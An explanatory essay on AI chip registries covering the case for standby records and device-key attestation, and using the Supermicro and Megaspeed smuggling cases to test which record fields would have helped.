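# AI chip registries: recording who holds advanced AI chips, and where, before any restriction is needed

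## What an AI chip registry is and why some want one before any restriction

An AI chip registry is a maintained list of individual AI chips, with the owner, location and status of each. Governments already keep similar lists of cars and nuclear material. No full registry of AI chips is known to exist, but researchers have been proposing them since 2023, often as a way to stop smuggling into China. Some researchers also want a registry because governments may one day want to slow or halt the most advanced AI development, and by then it may be too late to start tracking the chips. A registry kept for that reason, while no restriction depends on it, is a standby registry.

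### Chips, clusters and the route to a data centre

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known examples. Training a leading model takes a cluster, a large number of chips linked to work as one system. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the number at 10,000 or 100,000 chips, and adds that a few are enough to run the model once it is trained.

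Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were running, assuming chips start running three months after they are sold. The largest cloud companies own most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, and most leading AI developers use chips that belong to someone else.

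An AI chip passes through many companies on its way to a data centre. A company such as Nvidia designs it, and a factory, typically one run by the Taiwanese company TSMC, makes it with machines from the Dutch firm ASML. Other firms then package and test it. A server maker installs it in a server with several other chips, and the server goes to a data centre, either directly or through distributors and resellers in other countries. Google and Amazon put most of the chips they design into their own data centres, which shortens the route. The case for a registry rests largely on how few companies handle the chips at the start of this route compared with the end.

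The main legal limit on where these chips may go is US export control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export licence, rules on applications and checks on foreign buyers. In October 2022 the department began to refuse sales of high-performance chips to China. The aim, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, is to maintain US leadership in semiconductors. The restrictions have changed since then. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) discusses a later decision to sell China the H200, a more recent Nvidia chip. Enforcement is limited. BIS made about 1,000 end-use checks in 2021, nine in ten of them after the goods had shipped, according to *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald for CNAS, a Washington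 think tank.

### Records and restrictions

An AI chip registry records who has which chips, and where. A restriction limits who may have chips or what they may do with them. Convergence Analysis, a research group that examined a possible US registration rule in 2024, concluded that the rule would restrict nothing by itself but would make later restrictions more feasible, such as a cap on any one organisation's computing power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares a pause on AI training to a tripod whose legs are technical controls on the chips, traceability and regulation. A registry is part of the traceability leg. Without a registry's records, inspectors enforcing a rule would have to guess what they had missed.

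Many proposed registries would support existing restrictions rather than prepare for future ones. The list that Fist and Grunewald want would support export controls already in force. The location checks in the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would do the same. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) explains that the bill would have companies verify that AI chips remain in authorised places. A registry's purpose affects which chips it lists. An export registry covers chips that leave the United States, but Barnett notes that most AI chips are in American data centres. It would therefore omit most of the hardware relevant to a government that wanted to limit the largest training runs.

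### How the proposal developed

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla*, described an early and detailed scheme for checking that nobody breaks agreed rules on training. Chips would save occasional snapshots of the model they were working on, developers would keep records of each training run, and the countries that produce chips would account for every one. This accounting would amount to a registry. The scheme needs it because inspectors would examine a random sample of the chips an owner declares, and would miss any the owner kept secret. Shavit intended the scheme for use if serious risks emerged, and conceded that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many of which governments might be unable to adapt or even locate.

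Avital Balwit described the basic idea in the magazine Asterisk the same year. Manufacturers already put a unique number on each chip. A registry would record that number with the owner's name, update the entry whenever the chip was sold or transferred, and note which chips had broken or gone out of service. Balwit treated tracking what the chips compute as a separate problem that calls for other tools, such as a requirement to register large training runs in advance.

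In October 2023, Fist and Grunewald wrote that the US Bureau of Industry and Security had no reliable way of knowing where exported chips were supposed to be, and recommended that it pilot a registry and inspect chips at random. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, sketched an international version in which producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to a ledger open to audit. But the nineteen authors disagreed about whether any of the measures they listed was desirable, and they wanted answers about privacy and about misuse by corrupt or oppressive governments before anyone set up such a ledger.

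In 2026, Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, asked what governments lose if they do nothing. The paper lists fifteen ways they could lose the ability to restrain AI development and grades each by how easily they could undo it. Barnett grades subversion of monitoring hardware as reversible and continued progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse. Losing track of existing chips or of new production falls in between, as "difficult". The grades are Barnett's own judgement and are not based on measurement. Barnett is more pessimistic in the text than in the table of grades, writing that a wide spread of AI hardware "might be effectively irreversible".

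### The standby argument

Set out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. AI chips come from a handful of factories, so it is easy to record them there.
2. Once chips have spread among many owners, it is hard to find them again.
3. Keeping the records costs little now.
4. Governments may later have good reason to limit large-scale AI, and would need to know where the chips are.

On this argument, governments should begin keeping records now, whatever they think about limits. Barnett also argues against waiting for a clearer signal, because nobody knows how much dispersal is too much and governments may recognise the threshold only after they have crossed it.

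There is good evidence that chips would be easy to record at the source. Balwit counted fewer than two dozen plants able to make advanced AI chips. Convergence Analysis estimated in 2024 that Nvidia and AMD held over 95 per cent of the market, so a US rule would need the cooperation of only two or three vendors. Sastry and colleagues argue that a secret factory making unlisted "ghost chips" is unlikely, because manufacturing anywhere near the state of the art is so difficult. In 2023 Balwit could write that every company designing advanced chips was American, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* now lists Huawei among the major vendors, beside Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. The US government therefore cannot make all the makers report, even though there are still few of them.

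The evidence on whether dispersed chips are hard to find is mixed. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives Grunewald and Fist's estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024. The width of that range shows how little outsiders can see. But most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of very large data centres, which a government could probably find without a registry.

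The remainder is the problem, because even a small one can be a lot of chips. One per cent of 20 million H100-equivalents is 200,000, twice the higher of Barnett's two figures for training a leading model. Whoever held them would still have to gather them in one place or train somewhat less efficiently across many sites.

Fist and Grunewald estimated that a pilot would cost under $1 million. A full programme, with staff and equipment for 30,000 inspections a year, would cost about $11 million a year, roughly 5 per cent of BIS's 2023 budget. These estimates cover only government spending, not companies' paperwork or diplomacy. Convergence Analysis thought the United States would have to drastically expand its Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which it claims authority over some goods made abroad with American technology, to make foreign firms report sales to each other. The group expected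 allies to object. Logging new chips at the factory therefore looks a good deal cheaper than tracking them around the world.

The fourth premise is a judgement that counting factories cannot settle. The records are worth keeping if *p* × *B* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that governments will want a limit, *B* is how much better things go if they have records when they do, and *C* is the cost of the records. With *C* in the tens of millions of dollars and records that could help prevent a catastrophe, even a low *p* would be enough. But this calculation assumes that the limit would do good. For anyone who expects it to do harm, *B* is negative, and cheap, accurate records are a worry because they make the limit easier to carry out.

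### Buterin's proposal for a pause

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, is an unexpected supporter of hardware controls. His philosophy, "d/acc", favours technologies that help people defend themselves without giving more power to central authorities. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin wrote that the most compelling criticism of this philosophy came from people in AI safety, who argued that such defences might take half a century to build, while superintelligence might be only about six years away.

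Buterin's first answer is legal liability for those who use, deploy or develop AI, with hardware controls only if liability turns out to be too weak. Buterin would then want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one to two years at a critical moment, to gain time to prepare. Buterin cites registering hardware and verifying its location as existing proposals, then suggests a more elaborate one. Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it receives a signature each week from each of three major international bodies. The same signatures would work for every device, so the three bodies could not keep one machine running without keeping all of them running. This is meant to prevent exemptions for armies and to avoid what Buterin dislikes about export controls, which restrict one side and rely on trust in the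 other. The scheme would not cover consumer devices.

Buterin argues that merely having this capability would do developers little harm until the critical moment. This is the standby argument for a registry, applied to a switch. The switch would replace part of the registry, because a chip that needs a signature to keep running would stop without one wherever it was. Records would still matter for chips that lack the switch, which today means the millions already sold.

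Buterin's target also shows roughly how complete such records would have to be. Cutting the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 by 90 per cent would leave 1.6 million, and cutting them by 99 per cent would leave 160,000. If authorities relied on the registry to find the hardware, they could not achieve even the 90 per cent cut if it missed more than a tenth of the computing power. The gain would also be short-lived. Buterin calls both liability and the pause temporary stopgaps because he expects that in five years a laptop will do what takes a supercomputer now.

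### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that limiting the spread of AI is the wrong aim. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call such policies nonproliferation and include export controls on hardware. They doubt that nonproliferation can work because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, states and rich companies can afford the training, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the price. They argue that monitoring data centres will therefore become less practical over time, and that a government that persists will need increasingly harsh measures.

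Narayanan and Kapoor also think that limiting who may build powerful models does damage. If only a few companies may build them, many applications will depend on the same few models, and one flaw will expose them all. A society that has relied on keeping models scarce will also be poorly prepared when one leaks. They would put the effort into resilience: early-warning systems, reports of AI incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and better defences where attacks would land.

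They would also reject a calculation that uses *p*. In their view, estimates of AI risk are based on neither similar past events nor a precise model, and they vary by orders of magnitude. They want policymakers to prefer measures that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

A standby registry does better on that test than the policies Narayanan and Kapoor attack. It denies nobody access to AI, and recording who holds how much computing power is close to the evidence-gathering they recommend. They also want policymakers to be readier to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. But their worry about escalation does apply to a registry. In a follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they ask supporters of extraordinary measures to specify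 where they would stop, and warn that otherwise the demands will keep growing. In the same essay, they call export controls on chips "a modest intervention". A registry that only lists owners is presumably more modest still.

The harder disagreement is about how much a delay is worth. Kapoor and Narayanan write that nuclear controls were enforceable to some degree because bombs need enriched uranium, and that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. They argue that nonproliferation can delay others by a few months at most, because models that anyone can download trail the best ones by only months. Shavit and Sastry's group regard chips as a physical bottleneck. Both sides are partly right. A shortage of chips can determine who trains a leading model first, but it has much less effect on who has a comparable model a year later.

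Buterin thinks one year of emergency effort could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that it expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. If that happens, a few months at the right point could matter enormously. The standby argument depends on the forecast having a fair chance of being correct and on a government that would use those months well.

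## What each record must contain: the chip, its owner and its user

A limit on large-scale AI would apply to particular companies and buildings, so a registry has to connect each chip with both. The serial number, owner and condition in Balwit's version of the record are not enough to do that. The company that owns a chip often neither runs it nor trains a model on it, and a technician can move a chip from one machine to another.

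### The fields

Each record identifies the chip by a unique number and gives its model name, since the model determines the chip's computing power. A registry is better off storing the model name than a figure in H100-equivalents, because a newer chip's advantage over the H100 depends on the kind of calculation, and analysts revise their conversions. A single, separate conversion table can then be used for every chip of that model.

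Each record must also identify the companies involved. The owner has legal title to the chip. The operator runs the machine that contains it. The end user is whoever the computing is done for, such as an AI developer that rents a thousand servers from a cloud company. There may also be a beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately controls the chip through the legal owner and any companies in between.

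The site field holds an address, ideally down to the hall, and the amount of electrical power available there. The status field holds one of six terms: new, in storage, running, under repair, missing or destroyed. Recording storage matters because a chip in a box cannot be checked electronically.

The last field is a list of dated events that change one or more of the other fields, such as a sale, a lease, a move, a repair or scrapping. The registry should add a line for each event and keep the old ones, so that an official can find out who held a chip last March as well as who holds it today. Buyer and seller should both confirm a sale, because a seller reporting alone could clear a chip from its own holdings by naming a buyer that knows nothing about it. Scrapping needs evidence too, perhaps a recycler's certificate, because an owner could report a chip as destroyed and then pass it to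 a smuggler.

Here is an invented record for chip 0417-88213, a model with the computing power of two H100s.

| Date | Event | Owner | Operator | End user | Site | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2027 | Manufacture and first registration | Chip designer | None | None | Packaging plant, Taiwan | New |
| 20 April 2027 | Assembly into server S-5120 | Server maker | None | None | Factory, Mexico | In storage |
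| 2 June 2027 | Sale, with a bank loan secured on the server | Harbour Compute, Singapore | Harbour Compute | None | Warehouse, Malaysia | In storage |
| 15 July 2027 | Installation and first electronic check | Harbour Compute | Harbour Compute | Larch AI, two-year rental | Data centre, Malaysia | Running |
| 9 January 2028 | Fault; board leaves S-5120 | Harbour Compute | None | None | Server maker's depot, Malaysia | Under repair |
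| 21 February 2028 | Return, in server S-6002 | Harbour Compute | Harbour Compute | Larch AI | Data centre, Malaysia | Running |
| 30 August 2029 | Resale | Kestrel Cloud, Brazil | Kestrel Cloud | Many small customers | Data centre, Brazil | Running |

The chip's designer has first-hand knowledge of only the first line and perhaps the second. The rest has to come from server makers, owners, operators and repair depots. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that "along the path there are sources of leakages", according to the transcript in Decoding Fox News's *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee* (2026). A registry that relied on Nvidia's sales ledger would miss these leakages because they happen after the sales it records.

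### Chip, board, server and rack

An AI chip reaches its buyer inside several layers of equipment, each with its own identifying number. The chip sits on a board with its memory. In a common design, eight of these boards go into a server, and several servers fill a rack. Nvidia also sells racks that work as a single machine with 72 chips. Shippers and inspectors find servers easiest to work with because each comes in its own box with a label on the outside.

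A server's number is a poor substitute for the numbers of its eight chips. Someone could replace the boards that hold the chips with older ones and leave the server in place, and a registry that listed only servers would not show that the chips were gone. A rack's number, which covers 72 chips, has the same weakness.

A list of chips alone is more accurate but hard to use. An inspector cannot see the number on a chip under a heat sink inside a closed server, and would not know which of a thousand servers to open. So the registry must also record which board and server each chip is in, and since what date.

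Repairs would break those links first, even among honest owners. Suppose chip 0417-88213 leaves one server for repair in January and goes into another in February. If the repair depot reports nothing, the registry will still list the chip in its old server and will probably have no entry for its replacement there. An owner who wanted to hide a swap would call it a repair, which is a reason to require reports from the depot as well as the owner.

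### Printed numbers and device keys

A printed serial number is easy to copy. Many chips also hold a number that software can read, which lets an operator list thousands of chips without opening a case. But the operator controls the software and can make it return whatever number is in the registry.

A device key is much harder to copy, because the chip uses it without ever releasing it. The maker puts this private key into the chip at the factory and writes the matching public key into a certificate. The certificate is a small file, signed electronically by the maker, that links the public key to the chip's number. Only the private key can produce the chip's signature, which anyone with the public key can check.

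Attestation uses the pair as follows:

1. The registry's computer picks a long random number, the challenge, and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip combines the challenge with a description of its own state, such as the version of its built-in software, and signs the combination with its device key.
3. The chip returns the signature, the description and its certificate.
4. The registry's computer checks the maker's signature on the certificate. It then uses the public key in the certificate to check the chip's signature.
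5. If both are good, it finds the chip's number in the registry and adds the date of the check.

Let *r* be the challenge, *m* the description, *k* the private key and *K* the public key. The chip returns *s* = Sign(*k*; *r*, *m*), and the check succeeds if Verify(*K*; *r*, *m*, *s*) is true. The challenge must be random so that nobody can record a chip's replies and play them back after selling the chip. If *r* is 256 bits long, there are 2²⁵⁶ possible challenges, so an old reply will in practice never fit a new challenge.

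A successful check is evidence that a chip with that key had power and responded at that moment. It does not show who owns the chip or what it is used for. Locating the chip takes a separate test, such as timing how long its reply takes to arrive.

Some chips already on the market can do this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty ways to monitor or control AI hardware, describes the Nvidia H100 as having keys fused into it at manufacture and being able to produce attestation reports. Nvidia sells the feature to cloud customers who share hardware with strangers and want assurance that their data is safe. It also advertises it for the H200 and the later Blackwell chips. The H100 was the first Nvidia chip with the feature, so the older A100s still in service have only ordinary serial numbers. To get a signature from every chip, a registry would also need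 the cooperation of other makers, including Huawei.

Ansari notes that the H100's secure mode did not yet work for jobs that run on many chips at once. This is a serious obstacle to proving what a training run did, but it matters much less for a registry, which can challenge each chip separately.

The larger doubt is whether the keys would stay secret if the chip's owner tried to extract them. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, stress that such mechanisms need protection against physical attack, possibly by governments. Ansari lists a series of attacks on the protected area of Intel's processors, including SGAxe, in which researchers extracted the processors' attestation keys. Ansari therefore thinks engineers could soon build on today's commercial attestation, but that a version able to withstand a state with physical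 access to the chip still needs research. Deriving each key from tiny manufacturing differences in the silicon would leave no stored secret to read out, but this method also needs more research.

How much this matters depends on how much work it takes to extract each key. If a laboratory has to spend a week on every chip, a smuggler with 10,000 chips would struggle to extract them all, and the registry is safe enough in practice. If software can extract the key from every chip of a model, that model's keys identify chips little more reliably than stickers would.

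A break in the mathematics behind the signatures would be worse still, since it could affect several makers' chips at once. Ansari points out that when a cryptographic method built into hardware goes out of use, the owner has to replace the hardware. The Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that, the day before Huang's Senate appearance, the US National Security Agency and large technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption because advances in AI had put current systems at risk. A standby registry might not be put to real use for years, so its designers should probably want chips that can sign with more than one method.

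### The Supermicro indictment

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send AI servers to China without a licence: a co-founder of the Californian server maker Supermicro, the general manager of its Taiwan office and an outside broker. The fullest official summary is the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The account below is the prosecutors', and the law presumes the defendants innocent. Supermicro is not a defendant, and told Fortune that the alleged conduct broke its own rules (Gerut 2026, *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*).

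A company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and declared itself the end user. The servers went from Supermicro's Taiwan facilities to Company-1, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, servers worth at least $510 million went to China this way. They contained Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 chips, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, which summarises the indictment.

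The defendants allegedly stocked warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working replicas, and some were on display when Supermicro's compliance staff carried out an audit in August 2025. Prosecutors say surveillance cameras recorded the broker and an associate preparing the dummies for a Commerce Department check planned for that December. The two allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, put them on the dummies and their boxes, and repacked everything.

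A registry of printed serial numbers would not have helped against this, because an official checking the declared address would have found every number on the list. The list would also have shown the conspirators which stickers they needed.

Checking device keys would have exposed the replicas regardless of their stickers, because a replica cannot sign for a chip in China. An inspector could also have exposed them by plugging one in, since they did not work at all. Keys become necessary against a more careful fraud, in which the warehouse contains cheap working servers with old chips and the right labels. Those servers would start up normally and could even display the expected numbers on a screen, but they could not produce the missing chips' signatures.

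Keys would also have reduced the need to trust the auditor. The indictment alleges that the head of the Taiwan office arranged for a "friendly" auditor. If the chips send their signed replies straight to the registry, an auditor has much less to falsify.

Company-1 could still have evaded the check by keeping its servers in boxes and saying they were waiting for a data centre. The registry would need a rule for that, for instance that after six months in storage an inspector may choose some boxes and have the contents switched on. A better-equipped owner could put a small computer inside each dummy to forward the challenge over the internet to the real chip and return its genuine signature. An inspector on site can prevent this by cutting the machine's outside connections before the test, but this isn't possible in a remote check.

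The scheme began when Company-1 falsely named itself as the end user. A chip's key could not have corrected this, because its signature contains nothing about customers. The site field would have been more useful. Prosecutors say the conspirators produced false lease agreements to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for the chips it was buying, but a power supply is harder to fake than a lease. At roughly $34,000 for each chip and its share of the server, $2.5 billion buys about 74,000 chips, which would draw nearly 100 megawatts at 1.3 kilowatts each. A registry that recorded each site's power supply and confirmed it with the electricity company could have questioned the purchases well before they reached $2.5 billion.

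### Ownership, loans and rentals

A chip's legal owner may have little to do with it. A leasing company can own thousands of chips that its staff have never seen. Companies also borrow money against their chips. The borrower remains the owner, but the lender can seize the chips if the borrower stops paying, and a lender with a claim on all of a company's assets can influence the company long before then. The record should therefore name any lender that holds the chip as security. Officials would then also know that a default could move a large number of chips to a new owner in a single day.

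The end user is the hardest field to keep correct because of cloud rental. A cloud company may rent the same chip to a dozen customers in a week, and a registry entry for each would be of little use. Long rentals of thousands of chips are worth recording, however. Operators could keep their own customer logs and report only rentals above a certain size to the registry. Ansari notes that cloud companies already record the type of chip, the hours and the network connections for billing and to detect fraud.

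A customer could stay under the reporting size by splitting an order among several cloud companies. If the reporting size were low enough to catch each part, a registry could add the parts together, but only if it could tell that they belonged to the same customer. Shell companies, which have little business of their own and exist to hold assets or sign contracts for someone else, make that difficult. Setting up three of them costs almost nothing compared with the price of the chips.

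The usual way to find out who is behind a company is through rules on beneficial ownership. Ansari describes proposals for cloud companies to check who ultimately owns a customer, who its key staff are and what it wants the computing for. Laws in many countries require companies to identify anyone who holds more than 25 per cent of their shares, but a fixed percentage is easy to get round. Suppose firm A owns 60 per cent of firm B, and B owns 40 per cent of firm C, which holds the chips. Multiplying the shares gives A 24 per cent of C, just under the threshold, yet A controls B, and B may be C's largest shareholder by far. A chip registry would do better to ask who can decide where the chips go and what runs on them, and to request loan agreements and the largest customer contracts as well as the list of shareholders.

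Resale adds the risk of collusion. Requiring both the buyer and the seller to confirm a sale will catch one dishonest party, but not two who agree to lie. In the Supermicro case, the buyer was allegedly part of the scheme and would have confirmed a false record. A signed reply from the chip after delivery would at least show that the chip had been switched on.

Even where a sale is legal, the buyer on the invoice may be a stand-in. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Teter confirmed in December 2026 that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to sell H200 chips through two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that were reportedly fronts. Asked about reports that the firms might be used for smuggling, he questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. His position is at least arguable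 for export control, but such diversion does matter for a registry meant to support a later limit on training, because the limit would apply to whoever is doing the training, in China or anywhere else.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia, is the best public case for testing what these fields could do. The US government suspects it of helping China obtain restricted chips, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). US authorities also suspect a former executive, Alice Huang, of spying for China, which Beijing denies.

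The suspicious part of Megaspeed's history starts with a change of ownership. This account comes from the Council on Foreign Relations, which drew on reporting by the New York Times. In the autumn of 2023, the Commerce Department extended its ban on chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, in November, a holding company owned by Alice Huang transferred Megaspeed to a newly formed Singapore company. Four days after that, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Then the Chinese technology company Alibaba became its main customer, and Megaspeed went on to receive billions of dollars in financing, which it spent on chips. Its suppliers needed no export licence because Megaspeed was formally a Singaporean company.

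Public estimates of the purchases come from outside the company. Dubitsky (2026), in *Nvidia*, a fierce attack on Jensen Huang, cites a Bloomberg analysis of customs records, which found that at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware had gone to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's subsidiary in Malaysia. The hardware contained roughly 136,000 chips, at about $34,000 a chip. That is more chips than the larger of Barnett's two figures for training a leading model. Dubitsky also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba's Singapore arm had lent Speedmatrix money and taken its entire business as security.

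On 29 October 2026, Jensen Huang told an interviewer that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's use of its chips and "counted every one", according to *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026). But under oath before two House committees on 1 December, he did not recall or know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, or whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). At the Senate hearing on 3 December, senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who considers that number the most important fact the hearings could have established, called Huang's answers "evasive and noncommittal". Huang did say he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, as CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering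 questions on chip scandal* reported.

Nvidia may have a count of Megaspeed's chips in its files, but its own sales would be only part of the total. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-ship list in June 2025 after the company resisted attempts to inspect some of its equipment, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). Chips continued to arrive from other Nvidia customers. The Council on Foreign Relations names Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker on a US trade blacklist, as a possible source. Teter told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia may never have passed the block on to the server makers that supply Southeast Asia, and dated the block to October 2025, four months later than the other accounts. A public registry entry would have shown which date was right.

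With a registry, an official could have searched for and counted every chip whose owner or operator was Megaspeed or a company it controlled. This would have worked only if server makers, including Aivres, reported their sales and the registry linked subsidiaries to their parents. A search for the name "Megaspeed" alone might have missed all 136,000 chips at Speedmatrix. The registry's dated events would also have shown how many chips arrived after Nvidia stopped selling.

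The site field would have contained whatever address Megaspeed or its subsidiary declared. If some of the chips had left for China, the registry would have repeated the false declaration with a government's authority behind it. The status field would have been little better. The News International reports Huang's explanation that some of Megaspeed's equipment stayed in boxes before installation, so "in storage" would have been a plausible entry whether or not the machine was there. The date of each chip's last signed reply would have been more informative, because it would have separated the chips that somebody had switched on from those that had never sent one, and so given inspectors a list of boxes to open.

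The owner field would have been accurate but of little use, because Megaspeed and its new parent company were both Singapore companies. A beneficial-owner field that Megaspeed filled in itself might well have named only that parent. The change of ownership in November 2023 would have been a clue, because it came so soon after the new export rule. But it happened before most of the purchases, so records that began when the chips changed hands would have missed it. To catch it, the registry would need a history of each company as well as each chip.

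The lender and the end user would probably have been the most revealing entries. At the time, Chinese companies could legally rent abroad large numbers of chips that they were not allowed to buy, a gap the United States closed only in November 2026. Megaspeed would therefore have had little legal reason to hide its main customer. A record that named Alibaba as the main user and an Alibaba company as the lender, with a two-year-old Singapore firm in between, would not have proved smuggling, but it would have given an official good reason to send an inspector.

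Inspectors would then need to know how many missing chips are too many. Teter told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that in 2025, failing to confirm the location of up to 50 Blackwell chips might not have seemed a sign of smuggling. Fifty is less than 0.04 per cent of 136,000, and a company that size will lose track of a few boards, but those chips are worth about $1.7 million. If the registry marked each of the 50 as missing, an official could see at the next count whether they had turned up or another 50 had gone.

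## Which chips to cover and how to enter those already in use

Millions of home computers contain graphics processors that can do the same arithmetic as an AI chip, only more slowly. A registry that listed them all would be huge, and officials would learn little about AI from it. A registry therefore needs a threshold that defines which chips it covers. The threshold also determines how many of the chips already in use have to be found.

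### Thresholds by performance, number and power

US export controls select chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800. The controls cover chips that score 4,800 or more. They also cover some weaker chips with high performance for their area, because a maker could otherwise sell one large chip as several small ones. The Chip Security Act would apply to the same export classes, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

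A maker can apply this kind of threshold at the factory, before anyone knows who will buy the chip, but it can also design a chip to fall just below the threshold. Nvidia developed the H20 for China to comply with the export controls then in force. Chinese customers had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s by April 2025, when the United States began to require a licence for them too. A registry that used the export threshold would have listed none of these chips, although Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts their combined computing power at about 220,000 H100-equivalents.

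The H20 also would not have counted towards the country caps in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains that each country in a middle tier, which included Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, could have imported chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

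A registry can have a lower threshold than a ban, since listing a chip burdens its owner much less than a refused sale. Setting the threshold somewhat below the export limit would probably cover the next chip designed, like the H20, to fall just under that limit. A much lower threshold, though, would also cover gaming cards. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that if people learned to pool gaming cards for a large training run, covering those cards would raise serious privacy problems. They expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice anyone who tried such pooling on a large scale.

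A threshold can apply to owners, based on how many chips they hold, instead of to individual chips. Scher and Thiergart consider thresholds of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents without choosing one. Any of these would exempt a university with a few dozen chips, but an owner could stay below the threshold by splitting its chips among several companies or sites. The right threshold also falls as algorithms improve. At the rate Scher and Thiergart cite, about threefold a year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

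Scher and Thiergart suggest registering every data centre that draws more than a megawatt, which they equate with about 1,000 H100s. This would include buildings without any AI chips, because their owners could install some later. There are thousands or tens of thousands of such buildings, and when the paper came out, computing other than AI used more than 80 per cent of data-centre power. Some of the buildings run classified government networks, whose operators would be unlikely to welcome inspectors.

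The amount of computing power a megawatt can support also grows every year. Elsewhere in the paper, Scher and Thiergart put 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so one megawatt supports about 770 of them. They cite a 1.6-fold annual gain in chip performance per watt. If that continued for five years, a data centre just under the threshold could have ten times as much computing power as it can today.

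| Threshold | Figure | Includes | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of the chip | TPP of 4,800 | Every H100, H200 or B200, even one on its own | The H20 and most gaming cards |
| Number held | 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents | Large cloud companies and AI developers | Small holdings, including the pieces of a large one |
| Power of the data centre | 1 megawatt | Large data centres of every kind | Smaller sites, and chips still in boxes |

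Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to tracking buildings, and for a registry they are probably right. A holder could hide 5,000 unlisted chips in an ordinary data centre, but few factories could have made them. The other two thresholds are still useful. The maker could list every chip above the performance threshold, owners could be required to report more often as their holdings grew, and electricity records could help locate undeclared chips.

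### Who owns the chips already sold

Epoch AI has the best public estimates of who owns AI chips. They cover the about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The total has probably more than doubled since then, since the computing power sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, as Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

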